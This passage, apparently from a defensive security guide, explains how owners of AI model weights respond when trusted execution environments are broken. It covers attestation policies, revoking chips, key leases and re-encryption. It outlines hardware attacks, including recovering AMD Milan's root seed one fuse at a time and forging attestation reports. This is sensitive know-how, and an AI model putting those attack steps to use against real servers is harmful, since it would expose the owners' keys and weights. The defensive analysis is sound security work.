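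Some fixes don't change the version numbers. For the flaw described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD identifies patched servers by bit 5 of the report's platform flags, and its fix for Milan left the bootloader's version unchanged. A policy that checks only the bootloader's version would admit an unpatched Milan server. Asad and colleagues report that the latest report format also has two fields showing which mitigations were active at launch and which are active now. They warn that newer processors arrange the version numbers differently, so a verifier written for Milan's layout could compare the wrong ones.

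Conversely, a server can have a fix but be unable to prove it. After researchers found that an administrator could load malicious microcode, AMD released a microcode update for all affected platforms. Some of these platforms also needed an SEV firmware update before an attestation report could show the fix.

### When a chip can claim any version

The hash chain protects the owner only while the root seed stays secret. For the software-only extraction that *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported in May 2026, an attacker must control the host and rewrite the flash memory that holds the firmware. The two researchers rewrote the flash memory through the server's remote-management controller.

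The attack has two stages. The first, MilanLaunchy, exploits a flaw in how the boot ROM decrypts firmware to run the attacker's code on the security processor. The second, BadFuse, targets the fuses that store the root seed. AMD had prevented software from reading these fuses but not from burning more of them, which permanently changes each one from a 0 to a 1.

The attacker burns one fuse, restarts the server and looks at the attestation key, which changes if the bit was a 0 and stays the same if it was already a 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the original seed. In a second method, the attacker burns in their own public key, so that the chip accepts malicious firmware with a higher version number.

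With the seed, the attacker can compute the signing key for every version, so raising the minimum no longer excludes the chip.

AMD told the researchers on 29 April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. AMD's public bulletin, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and states that it is impossible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards.

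That reply holds for a server that keeps its current firmware, but a hostile operator can reinstall the old firmware. The boot ROM doesn't prevent this, and AMD can't change it in chips it has already sold. The 2021 defence relied on attestation to reveal that a server was running old firmware. An attacker who has extracted the seed can forge that attestation, so AMD's reply gives an owner no way to tell a genuine Milan report from a forged one. The paper demonstrates the extraction only on Milan.

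Owners who rely on Intel hardware face a similar problem after TEE.fail, an attack that extracted an attestation key from a fully updated server and has no firmware fix. In both cases, the owner has to use something other than the version to decide whether to release keys.

### Refusing one chip or admitting only listed chips

An attacker who forges a report can change the chip ID in it, but can't change the certificate that Intel or AMD issued for the key that signed it. To trace the report to the chip that key belongs to, the verifier should therefore take the chip ID from the certificate, or check that the ID in the report matches the one in the certificate.

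Refusing one chip ID makes sense when the owner knows which machine is compromised, for example because someone stole it or the log shows a key release that nobody requested. The owner can do this immediately in their own policy. Waiting for the vendor to revoke the chip's certificate takes longer, as *TEE Anchor* points out, because someone has to report the compromise and the vendor has to act on it. However, refusing one chip doesn't stop an attacker who buys another.

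Admitting only listed chips stops that attacker. An owner with a small number of servers can keep the list in the release policy. An owner who rents from several companies may prefer those companies to vouch for their own machines, and *TEE Anchor* describes a way to do this on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The company running the servers reads each chip ID from vendor-signed evidence and issues a certificate for it. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then looks for a matching company certificate, which adds about five milliseconds on Intel. If a server is sold or compromised, the company adds the server's certificate to a revocation list.

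The certificates name the chip ID because attestation keys change with every TCB update, and a company would otherwise have to reissue all its certificates each time.

Three other schemes have a similar purpose:

- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements also let an owner sign a statement about a machine's identifier. Intel includes them in its attestation software, and they work only with SGX and TDX.
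- AMD can provide a cloud company with its own signing key, called a VLEK, so that reports show which company's servers they came from. VLEK certificates don't contain a chip ID, so an owner who accepts them may be unable to refuse a single machine. The chip's own key also protects the delivery of the VLEK to the server, which means that extracting a Milan root seed could endanger the VLEK too.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of chips and their locations. Registration can involve members witnessing the machine in person, and each addition needs a majority vote.

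All of these depend on the honesty of whoever runs the listed machines. They stop an attacker from passing off a server at home as one in a guarded data centre, but they don't protect against a customer who attacks a server that the owner has listed.

### Refusing a whole generation of processors

If an attack requires only control of the host and firmware can't fix it, the owner may have to refuse every processor of the affected generation. After the Milan extraction, this is the safest choice for Milan servers that someone else administers. A chip list would not help there, because the administrator could extract the seed from a listed chip.

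An attestation report includes the processor's model, but an attacker with the root seed can forge that field. AMD signs each processor family's certificates with a separate intermediate key, and an attacker can't use a Milan seed to obtain a certificate for a newer chip. A verifier can therefore refuse Milan processors more reliably by rejecting Milan's intermediate certificate.

Refusing to release keys to affected processors is practical only if enough unaffected hardware is available. An owner could move from Milan to a newer AMD generation, but TEE.fail affects several current generations of Intel server processors. Refusing them all could leave the owner with nowhere to run a model, so the only workable option may be to release keys only to listed chips in buildings the owner trusts.

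### Refusing GPU firmware and revoked GPU certificates

If NVIDIA fixes a flaw in a GPU's firmware or driver, the owner adds the fixed version's measurements to the verifier's reference values and removes those of the vulnerable version. If the owner only adds the new values, unpatched servers will keep receiving keys.

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells model providers to update reference values before releasing production keys after any change to firmware, drivers or the hypervisor. It also advises keeping the old measurements when the software inside the virtual machine changes, in case the update has to be reversed. That is sensible for an ordinary update, but after a security fix the owner should keep the old measurements outside the active policy, because restoring them would let the vulnerable software receive keys again.

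NVIDIA can also revoke certificates, including the one that identifies a particular GPU, and a verifier can check their status with NVIDIA's online service. The owner can't force NVIDIA to revoke a certificate but can require this check before a key is released. The policy should block release when the status service doesn't respond, because the operator controls the server's network connection and might be able to block a check made from the server.

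In the two-TEE arrangement, the GPU never receives the file's key, but it would hold the decrypted weights, so refusing a vulnerable GPU still protects them.

### Pausing all release

The owner can stop all key release by disabling the master key or taking the key service offline. This suits the first hours after a disclosure, when the owner may not know whether an attacker can forge reports. It is also the right response if every available type of server is vulnerable and the owner can't trust the people who run the servers.

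NVIDIA's guidance lists emergency disablement as a change to prepare for, with a documented authority, an audit record and a recovery procedure. The owner should decide in advance who may order a pause outside working hours and what evidence is needed to end it.

Secret Network's developers froze registration of new machines on 4 October 2022, three days after researchers confirmed that a flaw in Intel processors could expose the network's master key, according to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*. The developers revoked their own credential with Intel's attestation service, so no new machine could get the signed result it needed to join. On 2 November they began to admit processor types that didn't have the flaw. The researchers suggest that the network could in future freeze registration automatically as soon as someone publishes an attack.

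A model usually stays online at first when key release is paused, because servers that already have the key continue to answer requests. But a server that restarts can't get the key again, and the owner can't add new servers. A short pause therefore causes little disruption, but the disruption grows as machines fail or demand rises.

| Measure | When to use it | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
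| Raise the minimum version | Firmware fixes the flaw and attestation can show the fix | An attacker who can forge reports for the newest version |
| Refuse one chip ID | The owner knows which machine is compromised | An attacker with another vulnerable chip |
| Admit only listed chips | Attackers could use hardware they own | A hostile operator of a listed chip |
| Refuse a processor generation | The flaw has no reliable fix but other processors are safe | Attacks that also work on the other processors |
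| Refuse GPU firmware or a GPU certificate | The GPU or its software is vulnerable | A break of the CPU's TEE |
| Pause all release | The facts are unclear, or no available server is safe | Misuse of keys that servers already hold |

### Stopping at once or allowing a grace period

After a vendor publishes a fix, the owner can immediately stop releasing keys to unpatched servers or continue for a limited time. According to Intel's documentation, its Trust Authority service applies each TCB recovery as soon as Intel publishes it, but a cloud provider needs time to patch its whole fleet. Servers can therefore become out of date overnight, and an owner may need to accept them for a grace period to keep a business running. Intel's SGX guidance also warns that immediate enforcement could deny service to a large percentage of users.

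Patching can be slow. In *SoK*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues studied six motherboard vendors and six well-known SGX flaws, and found that vendors took about 52 days after disclosure to release updates for half of their product lines. Operators then had to install them.

A sample policy in Trust Authority's documentation accepts a server if it has one of the four statuses that mean it has all the latest patches, or if less than seven months have passed since the date of its TCB level. The seven months start when Intel publishes that level, not when it discloses a new flaw. A server at the level of 12 August 2025 would pass until 12 March 2026, only 30 days after TCB-R 21. A server at the level of 13 May 2025 would pass until 13 December, four months after TCB-R 20. An owner who wants a predictable limit should count from the disclosure.

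The sample code also has a misleading comment, which says that a server must meet both conditions when the code accepts either. If an owner changed the code to match the comment, it would refuse even fully patched servers starting seven months after the latest recovery. A server at the TCB-R 21 level would have stopped receiving keys on 10 September 2026, even though no newer level was available.

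The case against a grace period is that a leaked key can't be made secret again, whereas an outage is temporary. Secret Network shows how little time an attacker needs. For eight weeks after Intel's flaw became public on 9 August 2022, anyone could buy a vulnerable computer, register it and receive an encrypted copy of the master key, all without special expertise. The attacker could extract the key months later without contacting the network again.

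Intel's own status values gave no protection during those weeks. Intel had planned the TCB recovery for 7 March 2023, seven months after disclosure, and later brought it forward to 29 November 2022. Until then, vulnerable machines could pass attestation even though code for the attack was public. Owners who request early reference data now avoid most of this delay.

PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs on computers, shows what happens if a grace period never ends. Its developer accepted machines with an out-of-date status because few customers would install a BIOS update to watch a film. Van Schaik and colleagues used an old, known attack to extract the attestation keys from one such machine, then obtained disc-decryption keys from the developer's key service.

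The argument for stopping key release is usually stronger for model weights, because they may stay valuable for as long as the model does and a thief needs the key to be released only once. A grace period makes more sense for secrets that expire within hours. Pausing release also disrupts service less than it may first appear, because it does not affect servers that are already running.

Whether to allow a grace period for patching depends mostly on who runs the servers. If the flaw requires control of the host and the owner's staff have that control, a grace period of a few weeks may be reasonable. If a customer runs the server, the customer is a possible attacker, and a grace period would give them time to act. An owner with both kinds of server can allow a grace period only for listed chips in its own buildings and require everyone else to patch before receiving keys.

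The type of fix determines how long a grace period needs to be. For TCB-R 21, operators have to update the TDX module, which they can do without a restart if the host software supports it. TCB-R 20 required a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer, which can take weeks to arrive. If no fix is planned, a grace period only postpones the decision about key release.

The owner should stop releasing keys at once if the attack code is public, if there is evidence that someone has already used the attack, or if the release policy would accept one forged report for many models' keys. The case for stopping is also stronger if the owner has spare capacity on safe hardware, because the owner can move the model instead of shutting it down. The owner can be more patient if the attack can do little more than cause a crash, or if the weights are due for public release anyway.

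### When a block stops the wrong servers

An owner who uses Intel's early data is also exposed to its errors first. In mid-May 2025, the early data for TCB-R 19 began to require a BIOS update on processors for which a microcode update through the operating system should have been enough. Servers that had the necessary fix could therefore fail a strict policy. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* (Scott_R_Intel) attributed the error to an implementation oversight and announced a correction for 8 August, nearly three months later. Infrastructure providers then had to obtain new certificates, and customers who kept copies of the reference data had to refresh them.

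This is a reason to prepare an exception procedure. An owner who has checked a server's microcode by other means could allow its chip ID for a limited time, without going back to year-old data for every server.

A block can also miss servers it was meant to stop. Besides a status, Intel's verification library returns the IDs of the security advisories that affect a server. One of Trust Authority's sample policies refuses a server if any of these IDs is on a deny-list. But the library left out advisories about the TDX module. After the November 2024 recovery, Intel gave the example of a server that should have had seven advisory IDs but had only five.

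The problem continued with TCB-R 20, when up to three advisories could be missing. As a workaround, Intel added the missing IDs to another part of the reference data. This corrected the list for servers where both the TDX module and other components were out of date, but not for servers where only the module was. A deny-list aimed at a flaw in the module could therefore admit servers that had the flaw. Intel's sample allow-list, which accepts a server if all of its advisory IDs are on an approved list, has the same weakness because a missing ID can't cause a refusal.

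Versions 1.14 to 1.23 of the library omitted security information, according to an advisory that Intel (2026) published in August. The status value remained correct throughout, so a policy that refused every *OutOfDate* server would have worked. Intel fixed the library in version 1.24 in late 2025. An owner who uses advisory IDs should check the library's version and test the status first.

Microsoft's Azure Key Vault lets an owner mark a key's release policy as immutable, after which nobody can edit it. This stops an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account from rewriting the policy, but it also prevents the owner from raising a minimum version or removing a chip from the list. The owner can still disable the key, which stops every release of it, and set up a new key with a new policy.

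A middle option is for the fixed policy to require approval from a particular verifier, while the owner keeps the version numbers and chip lists in the verifier's settings. The owner can then respond to a break within minutes by changing those settings, but has to protect them as carefully as the key, because an attacker who can edit them can get a vulnerable server approved.

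## Cutting off servers that already hold a key

Pausing key release does not affect servers that are already running, because a server normally requests the data key only once, when it starts. Until it restarts, it can keep serving the model on the same vulnerable hardware.

### What disabling the master key does to a running server

Disabling the master key doesn't stop a running server either. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains why with the example of an encrypted virtual disk. When someone attaches the disk to a virtual machine, AWS uses the master key to decrypt the disk's data key and loads the data key into the server's encryption hardware. If the owner then makes the master key unusable, the machine can keep using the disk, because the hardware needs only the data key. AWS removes the data key when someone detaches the disk, and the next attempt to attach it fails.

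Once a model server has loaded the weights into GPU memory, it no longer needs the data key, so erasing that key alone wouldn't stop the server from answering requests.

Some cloud providers can shut down a virtual machine when its owner disables the master key for its disks. Microsoft does this automatically on Azure, where disk reads and writes generally start to fail after an hour. According to Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys*, Google takes up to seven hours and does it only if the owner turned on that option for the machine.

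These features respond to the keys for the provider's own disks, not to a data key that a separate key service sent to a TEE. An owner could still use them to shut down virtual machines remotely by giving each one a disk whose master key exists only for that purpose. The owner would depend on the provider to carry out the shutdown.

When a key is disabled, the change also takes time to spread through the key service. According to AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*, this takes less than a few seconds in most cases and several minutes in some. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency*, a disabled key version usually remains usable for up to a minute, but in exceptional cases for several hours. For faster cutoff, Google advises removing the user's permission to use the key, which takes effect within seconds.

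### Ending the virtual machine

The most direct way to cut off a server is to end its virtual machine. The chip's encryption key for that machine is then gone, so anything left in the memory modules is unreadable. The GPU's memory also has to be cleared. On NVIDIA's H100, the reset that turns confidential mode on or off clears it, so the owner should ask for that reset before anyone reuses the GPU. Pausing the virtual machine isn't enough, because a paused machine keeps the weights' key in memory and can resume using it.

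Shutting down a server that already holds a key depends on the server's operator. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* tells model providers to disable remote login in their images, so they can't log in and shut the machine down themselves. They have to ask the operator to do it or build a stop command into the image.

Waiting for a server to restart is an unreliable way to cut it off. When NVIDIA released the H100's confidential mode, a virtual machine had to restart after encrypting as much data as AES-GCM safely allows, but the timing would depend on the machine's traffic, so the restart might not come when the owner needed it.

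### Repeated attestation and key leases

An owner can also build the cut-off into the virtual machine's image, so that it doesn't depend on a command arriving. The virtual machine repeats its startup attestation at set intervals. If the owner has raised the minimum version, an unpatched server fails its next check. NVIDIA recommends regular attestation, but a failed check doesn't stop anything by itself, so the image must include code that then ends the service.

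Repeated attestation won't catch an attacker who can forge reports, and it can miss one who broke into the virtual machine after launch.

With a key lease, the key service sends the data key with an expiry time, and the server must pass attestation again before then to renew the lease. If the server can't renew, its software stops answering requests and erases both the key and the weights from memory. An operator can't avoid this by cutting the network connection, because the server must receive a renewal to keep running.

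A lease works only if the image's code runs as written and the clock is accurate. Virtual machines often get the time from the host, so a hostile operator might extend a lease by slowing the clock, unless the processor provides a counter that the host can't change.

A long-lived attestation certificate is a poor substitute for a lease. Fortanix (2026) makes its certificates for protected applications valid for 90 days, so an owner who relied on their expiry to cut off a server could wait up to three months.

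A setting on NVIDIA GPUs could make a lease harder to bypass. The driver uses a "ready-state" to track whether the system has passed attestation. NVIDIA warns operators not to set it to 0 once the system has passed, because the driver then fails to load until someone resets the whole virtual machine. If a lease renewal failed, the image's software could end the service and then set the value to 0, so that nobody could start the model again without a reset and a new key request.

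### Cached keys and decrypted local copies

A server may also have stored the data key or the decrypted weights on disk. NVIDIA allows decrypted weights only in protected memory or, if the policy permits it, in encrypted storage inside the virtual machine. Temporary decrypted files stay in the virtual machine's protected storage, and the machine deletes them at shutdown.

That clean-up code may never run if the virtual machine crashes or the operator kills it. An owner can guard against this by encrypting the temporary storage under a random key that exists only in the machine's memory. The files then become unreadable once the machine stops, whatever the cause.

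A permanent local cache is riskier. It can speed up restarts, but if the server can open the cache without contacting the key service, it can start the model even after the owner has disabled the key.

### What a hostile operator can prevent

When asked to cut off access, a cooperative operator can terminate the machines, reset the GPUs and delete the caches within hours, but a hostile one can ignore the request. If the compromise allows writing to protected memory, as Mior does, the operator may also be able to disable the code that enforces the lease.

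An operator who has already read the key or the weights can keep a copy on another computer, and the owner can't delete it remotely. Shutting down the server still prevents further reading of its memory, but the owner has to judge separately whether the weights are still secret.

### The order of the shutdown

1. **Pause key release and lease renewals.** If the owner started by ending virtual machines, they could restart on the same vulnerable hardware and get the key again. The owner should remove the servers' permission to use the key, then request a harmless test key under the same restrictions to confirm that the service refuses.
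2. **Record which machines received which key.** The owner should do this after the pause has spread, so that the list includes the last releases, and before ending the machines, whose own logs may disappear. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lists the details to log for each release, including the virtual machine's identity, the policy version, the time and the decision. The list doesn't include the chip ID, which the owner should add. NVIDIA keeps confidential model names out of these logs, so the owner also needs a private record of which key opens which model.
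3. **Patch the servers or find replacements.** Doing this before ending the old machines limits the outage. The owner has to approve the new configuration in advance, because an emergency change to any measured component blocks key release until someone has reviewed and registered the new measurement.
4. **Restart on accepted hardware.** The owner resumes release under a policy that admits only the patched or replacement servers, moves users' requests to them, and has the operator end the remaining old machines.
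5. **Disable the old key.** This comes last because the accepted servers may need the old key until the owner has prepared files they can open with a new one. Disabling a master key also blocks every other data key wrapped under it, so the owner must first check which other models depend on it.

The owner should disable the old key rather than delete it. AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a master key that it generated. The key is unusable during that time, as a disabled key would be, but deletion then makes everything encrypted under it permanently unreadable, including backups.

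This order leaves vulnerable servers running while the owner prepares new ones. If the attack code is public or the operator is a suspect, the owner should shut down the old servers as soon as the list is complete and accept the outage.

### A timeline for 200 servers

Suppose an owner has 200 servers, all of a type that a new attack can compromise. A cloud provider runs 160 of them and follows the owner's instructions. A customer runs the other 40 and doesn't reply.

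Each server has a 24-hour lease and renews it only when it expires. The expiry times are spread evenly over the day, so about eight servers renew each hour. The owner pauses all releases and renewals two hours after the disclosure, and the software enforcing the leases works as intended.

| Hours after disclosure | What happens | Provider's suspect servers still serving | Customer's suspect servers still serving |
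|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers publish the break | 160 | 40 |
| 2 | The owner pauses releases and renewals | 160 | 40 |
| 8 | The first patched servers are ready, and the provider starts ending old machines | 120 | 30 |
| 14 | The provider has ended all its old machines | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | The customer's leases continue to expire | 0 | 10 |
| 26 | The last lease expires | 0 | 0 |

A suspect server can keep serving for at most the time the owner takes to decide, plus the time the pause takes to spread, plus the length of the lease. Here the owner takes 2 hours and the lease lasts 24, so the limit is 26 hours plus the spreading time, which is usually a minute or less. If the pause took three hours to spread, a server could renew its lease just before the pause took effect and continue until hour 29. Without leases, the customer's 40 servers could continue until they next restarted.

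Expiring leases also reduce capacity before any replacement is ready. By hour 8, 50 of the 200 servers have stopped. An owner without spare servers could keep renewing leases for the servers in its own buildings and refuse to renew the rest.

Renewing early lets servers keep running through a longer outage of the key service, but it delays the cut-off for most of them. If each server renewed its 24-hour lease every hour, all of them would have at least 23 hours left when the pause began, enough to continue through a 23-hour outage. But at hour 20, all 40 of the customer's servers would still be running, instead of 10, and they would stop between hours 25 and 26.

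A one-hour lease would reduce the maximum from 26 hours to three, but an hour-long outage of the key service would stop the whole fleet. AWS says that some of its services cache data keys for between five minutes and 24 hours after a customer denies access to a key in an external key store, so a 24-hour lease matches the slowest of them. A shorter lease makes sense for servers that a customer runs, because the owner of the weights may have no other way to stop them.

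### Testing whether revocation works

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the model provider has disabled a key. The server should fail to decrypt the model during boot or startup, and the service must not run with "stale access", meaning access left over from before the provider disabled the key. NVIDIA tells testers to keep the key-release denial, the key's ID, the policy version and the startup error as evidence. It sets the same test for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many servers, and extends it to other secrets the key broker holds.

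A separate rotation test checks that, after the owner approves a new key, the retired key is unavailable under the policy and an audit record shows the change.

Before disabling anything, the owner should check that the server can start normally with a test key. Otherwise, an unrelated fault could look like a successful revocation. A key service outage also prevents startup, but the server may get the key once the service recovers. The owner should therefore confirm that the policy denied the key request, not just that the server failed to start.

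The disabled-key test covers only startup, so a fleet could pass it even if servers that were already running never stopped after a revocation. An owner who uses leases should also disable a test key while a server is running and check that the server stops when its lease expires.

In a real shutdown, the clearest warning is a server that restarts after the owner disables the key and still serves the model normally. The key-release log helps to find the cause. If it shows a successful release after the owner disabled the key, the change may not have spread, or the owner may have disabled the wrong key. If it shows no release after that point, the server probably used a cached key or a decrypted local copy.

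A server that never restarts produces no denial, so the operator has to check whether it is still working after its lease should have expired. If it is, the cut-off has failed. NVIDIA's guidance lets operators check this through measurements such as throughput and GPU utilisation, without revealing users' requests or the weights. In the Fortanix version, NVIDIA also has operators monitor attestation heartbeats, the regular signals that a server's attestation is still working. A server that keeps serving after its heartbeats stop also needs to be investigated.

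## Choosing between rewrapping the data keys and re-encrypting the weights

After shutting down the vulnerable servers, the owner still has to deal with the keys those servers held. If an attacker copied a data key, that key can still decrypt the weight file after the owner disables the master key. Cloud providers use the word "rotation" for several operations, most of which leave the data key unchanged.

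### Rotation, rewrapping and re-encryption

Let M₁ and D₁ be the current master key and data key, and M₂ and D₂ the new ones. E(K, X) is X encrypted under the key K. The owner's storage contains a wrapped data key, E(M₁, D₁), and a weight file, E(D₁, weights).

| Operation | Wrapped data key afterwards | Weight file afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic master-key rotation | E(M₁, D₁), unchanged | E(D₁, weights), unchanged |
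| Rewrapping | E(M₂, D₁) | E(D₁, weights), unchanged |
| Full re-encryption | E(M₂, D₂), or E(M₁, D₂) if M₁ is still safe | E(D₂, weights) |

Automatic rotation creates new master-key material on a schedule. AWS does this every 365 days by default, and the owner can also order a rotation at any time. The key's ID stays the same. AWS uses the new material to wrap new data keys and keeps the old material so that existing files still open. *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* warns that rotation doesn't replace any data keys or re-encrypt any data, and won't mitigate the effect of a compromised data key.

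In separate guidance, AWS recommends rotating master keys only when a regulation, contract or business policy requires it, on the grounds that rotation adds no security when the old key material is kept. This is slightly overstated, since rotation would protect data keys wrapped afterwards from someone who had stolen the old material. But after a TEE break, rotating the master key would not stop a leaked data key from working.

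To retire a master key, the owner has to create a separate one and move the data keys to it, because they can't delete only the old material and keep using the same master key. If AWS generated the material, the owner can delete it only by deleting the whole master key. If the owner imported the material, they can delete one version, but the master key then stops working altogether.

Rotation is also easy to confuse with revocation. OpenAI lets business customers protect their data with master keys that they control. According to OpenAI, rotation creates new key material for new data and doesn't affect access to old data, whereas revocation ends access to everything encrypted with the previous keys. OpenAI's cached keys can take an hour to expire after a revocation, and then customers can no longer use their fine-tuned models or read their old ChatGPT conversations.

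According to OpenAI, customers sometimes revoke a key when they mean to rotate it. This can happen when they switch an alias, a name that points to a master key, to a different key. In an ordinary AWS application, the same switch leaves old files readable, because AWS finds the right key from information stored with the wrapped data key. An owner should therefore try such a change on a test file first.

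To rewrap a data key, the key service unwraps it with the old master key and wraps it under a new one. In AWS's (2024) worked example of a compromised master key, the owner rewraps the data keys before disabling the old master key. Once that key is disabled, the service can't use it to unwrap them. Rewrapping takes the same time for a small file as for a terabyte, because only the short wrapped key changes.

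S3, AWS's file storage service, has offered rewrapping as a single operation since January 2026. AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026) says it changes "the encryption key of your objects", which an owner could mistake for full re-encryption. AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data* explains that S3 re-encrypts only the data key, moves no data and typically finishes in milliseconds. Older versions of a file and copies in other storage areas need separate requests.

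The S3 operation also changes only the encryption that S3 applies. If the owner encrypted the weights before uploading them, so that only an approved TEE could decrypt them, S3's encryption is an extra outer layer. Changing that layer does not change the owner's data key or its wrapping.

Full re-encryption replaces the data key itself:

1. On a trusted machine, decrypt each chunk with D₁ and check its tag. An owner who keeps a readable copy of the weights on such a machine can start from that copy.
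2. Generate D₂ at random and encrypt every chunk under it.
3. Wrap D₂ under a master key that the attacker can't use, and set its release policy.
4. Sign the new header, if the file format has one, and test that an approved server can load the file.
5. Delete the old file and the old wrapped key from every place the owner controls.

In CryptoTensors, the owner has to replace every tensor's data key. The time and cost of re-encryption grow with the size of the file.

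### What each operation achieves

Each row of this table describes an attacker who holds only the item named. The rewrapping column applies when the owner also disables the old master key, and the last column applies when the owner follows all five steps above.

| What the attacker holds | Automatic rotation | Rewrapping | Full re-encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the key service | No effect, because the service still unwraps old and new data keys | Stops requests through the old master key | Also replaces any data key the attacker has already obtained |
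| The master key | Protects only data keys wrapped later | Protects data keys whose old wrapping the attacker never copied | Protects the new file even if the attacker copied the old wrapped key |
| A wrapped data key | No effect | Stops the service from unwrapping the stolen copy | Also means that the stolen copy can't lead to the new file |
| The data key | No effect | No effect | Protects the new file, but old copies still open |
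| The encrypted file | No effect | No effect, and the key that opens it stays in use | Takes the key that opens it out of use, so a later server break can't expose it |
| The decrypted weights | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The first row also requires the owner to remove the attacker's access. Otherwise the attacker can request D₂ as easily as D₁, and re-encrypting the weights achieves nothing.

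Owners usually store the wrapped data key next to the encrypted weights, so an attacker who copied the storage probably has both and needs only the master key to read the weights. After a master key leaks, rewrapping is therefore enough only if the owner can show that nobody copied the wrapped keys. Without reliable storage logs, it is safer to assume that the data keys have leaked too.

The row for the encrypted file shows why re-encrypting can help even before a break. Suppose someone copied the file last year but has no key. If the owner keeps using D₁, the next TEE break could expose D₁ and let the thief decrypt that copy. The owner can prevent this by re-encrypting the weights under D₂ and destroying every copy of D₁ before the break, which could then expose only D₂, a key that doesn't decrypt the stolen file.

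### Why a TEE break usually calls for re-encryption

Suppose that on Monday a customer uses a newly published attack to read D₁ from a server's memory. On Tuesday, the owner rewraps D₁ under M₂ and disables M₁. On Wednesday, the customer gets a copy of the weight file from a badly protected storage account and decrypts every chunk with D₁. The customer never has to unwrap D₁, so it doesn't matter which master key protects it.

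If the owner had instead re-encrypted the weights under D₂ on Tuesday and deleted the old file, Wednesday's copy would be useless to the customer. Re-encryption would not have helped if the customer had already copied the old file on Monday.

In most TEE breaks, the attacker is in the same position as this customer, because the server holds the data key. If the master key stayed in the key service, rewrapping would replace only the master key, which the attacker could not have read from the server. CryptoTensors also sends the master key to the server, so the owner needs a new master key and a new data key for every file protected by the old master key.

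After a break, the owner can sometimes re-encrypt only some of the models. Take again the owner of twelve models who lets a customer run one of them, and suppose that one master key protects all twelve data keys. If the attack only reads memory, the owner can re-encrypt the customer's model and rewrap the other eleven data keys under a new master key. The owner can then disable the old master key without taking those eleven models offline.

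If the attacker can forge attestation reports, all twelve data keys are suspect at first. The owner can avoid re-encrypting a model if a complete key-service log shows that the attacker couldn't have received or read its data key. Without such a log, the owner should re-encrypt all twelve models.

Rewrapping alone suits a different kind of incident, such as a leak of imported master-key material from the owner's backup when the wrapped keys were stored elsewhere. AWS says the key material it generates never leaves its hardware, so this risk mainly concerns owners who import their own key material or run their own key service.

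*Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, a draft design by Zhou and Yin, assumes that attackers can compromise TEEs and makes re-encryption routine. Its storage service keeps re-encrypting an application's data under changing keys, and servers receive only the latest ones. When a server becomes suspect, the key service stops sending it new keys, so it loses access to later data.

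Routine re-encryption is more useful for a database than for model weights. A database gains new records that a thief with an old key can't read, but a re-encrypted weight file contains the same weights as before. Re-encryption would still stop a thief with an old data key from opening a file stolen later, as in the Monday-to-Wednesday example.

### The proof that rewrapping does not restore secrecy

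*Key Rotation for Authenticated Encryption* (Everspaugh, Paterson and colleagues, 2017) gives the first formal analysis of the envelope encryption that Amazon and Google use. It uses a security game in which the attacker knows some master keys but not others.

The attacker chooses two messages, and the game encrypts one under a master key the attacker doesn't know. The attacker wins by working out which message was encrypted. The attacker can also have the encrypted file moved to another master key. If the attacker knows that key, the game returns the new wrapped data key but not the moved file.

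With envelope encryption, that always lets the attacker win. Rewrapping never changes the data key, so the attacker can unwrap it with the known master key and decrypt the original file. Everspaugh and colleagues could prove the scheme secure only against an attacker who knows no master keys. They call this notion of security weak, because key rotation is meant to provide security after a key leaks.

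An attacker with a leaked data key can also forge the file. They can encrypt different contents under that key and store them with the original wrapped key, and the result will pass the cipher's checks without the attacker ever having had the master key. An attacker with write access to the storage could therefore replace a model with an altered one. CryptoTensors' signed header should detect the substitution, but AES-GCM alone would not.

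Everspaugh and colleagues fixed both weaknesses with a scheme called KSS, which runs at about the speed of ordinary envelope encryption. KSS splits the data key into two parts, wraps one and stores the other with the file. Each rotation splits the key differently, so a newly wrapped part is useless without the matching stored part. KSS also adds an encrypted hash of the contents to detect substitutions.

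KSS doesn't protect against an attacker who has combined the two parts. Everspaugh and colleagues describe an intruder who briefly controls both the key server and the storage, and computes and copies every file's data key. The stolen data keys still open the files after the owner removes the intruder and moves everything to new master keys. A TEE break has the same result, because a server must combine the two parts to decrypt the weights.

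Everspaugh and colleagues argue that a stolen data key helps even an intruder who could have read the files during the break-in, because the key is far less data to smuggle out. This argument is especially strong for model weights, which are such large files.

"Key Rotation for Authenticated Encryption" therefore proposes a stricter test, called re-encryption indistinguishability. The attacker submits two encrypted files and may know everything about them, including their data keys. A challenger re-encrypts one of them under a master key the attacker doesn't know and returns the result. If the attacker can't tell which file it was, then nothing they knew about the old file helps against the new one. Envelope encryption and KSS both fail, because the old data key opens the returned file. Decrypting a file and encrypting it again under a new random data key passes.

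### Updatable encryption

Ordinary re-encryption exposes the decrypted weights to the machine that performs it. With updatable encryption, the storage server can move a file to a new key without access to its contents. The owner computes a short token from the old and new keys and sends it to the server, which uses it to transform the file. The token's size doesn't depend on the size of the file.

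*Improving Speed and Security in Updatable Encryption Schemes* (Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter security goal. Someone who sees an updated file should be unable to distinguish it from a newly encrypted one or tell how many times the server has updated it. The number of updates can be sensitive. For example, if a national database creates a record at each birth and updates it yearly, that number reveals the person's age. For weights, it might reveal how often the owner has responded to a compromise, which seems a minor leak.

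Their faster scheme adds a layer of encryption with each update:

1. The owner encrypts the file under D₁ and puts D₁ in a small header, which the owner encrypts under a private header key.
2. To update the file, the owner downloads only the header and generates D₂ and a new header key.
3. The owner sends the server D₂ and a new encrypted header, from which the owner can later recover both D₁ and D₂.
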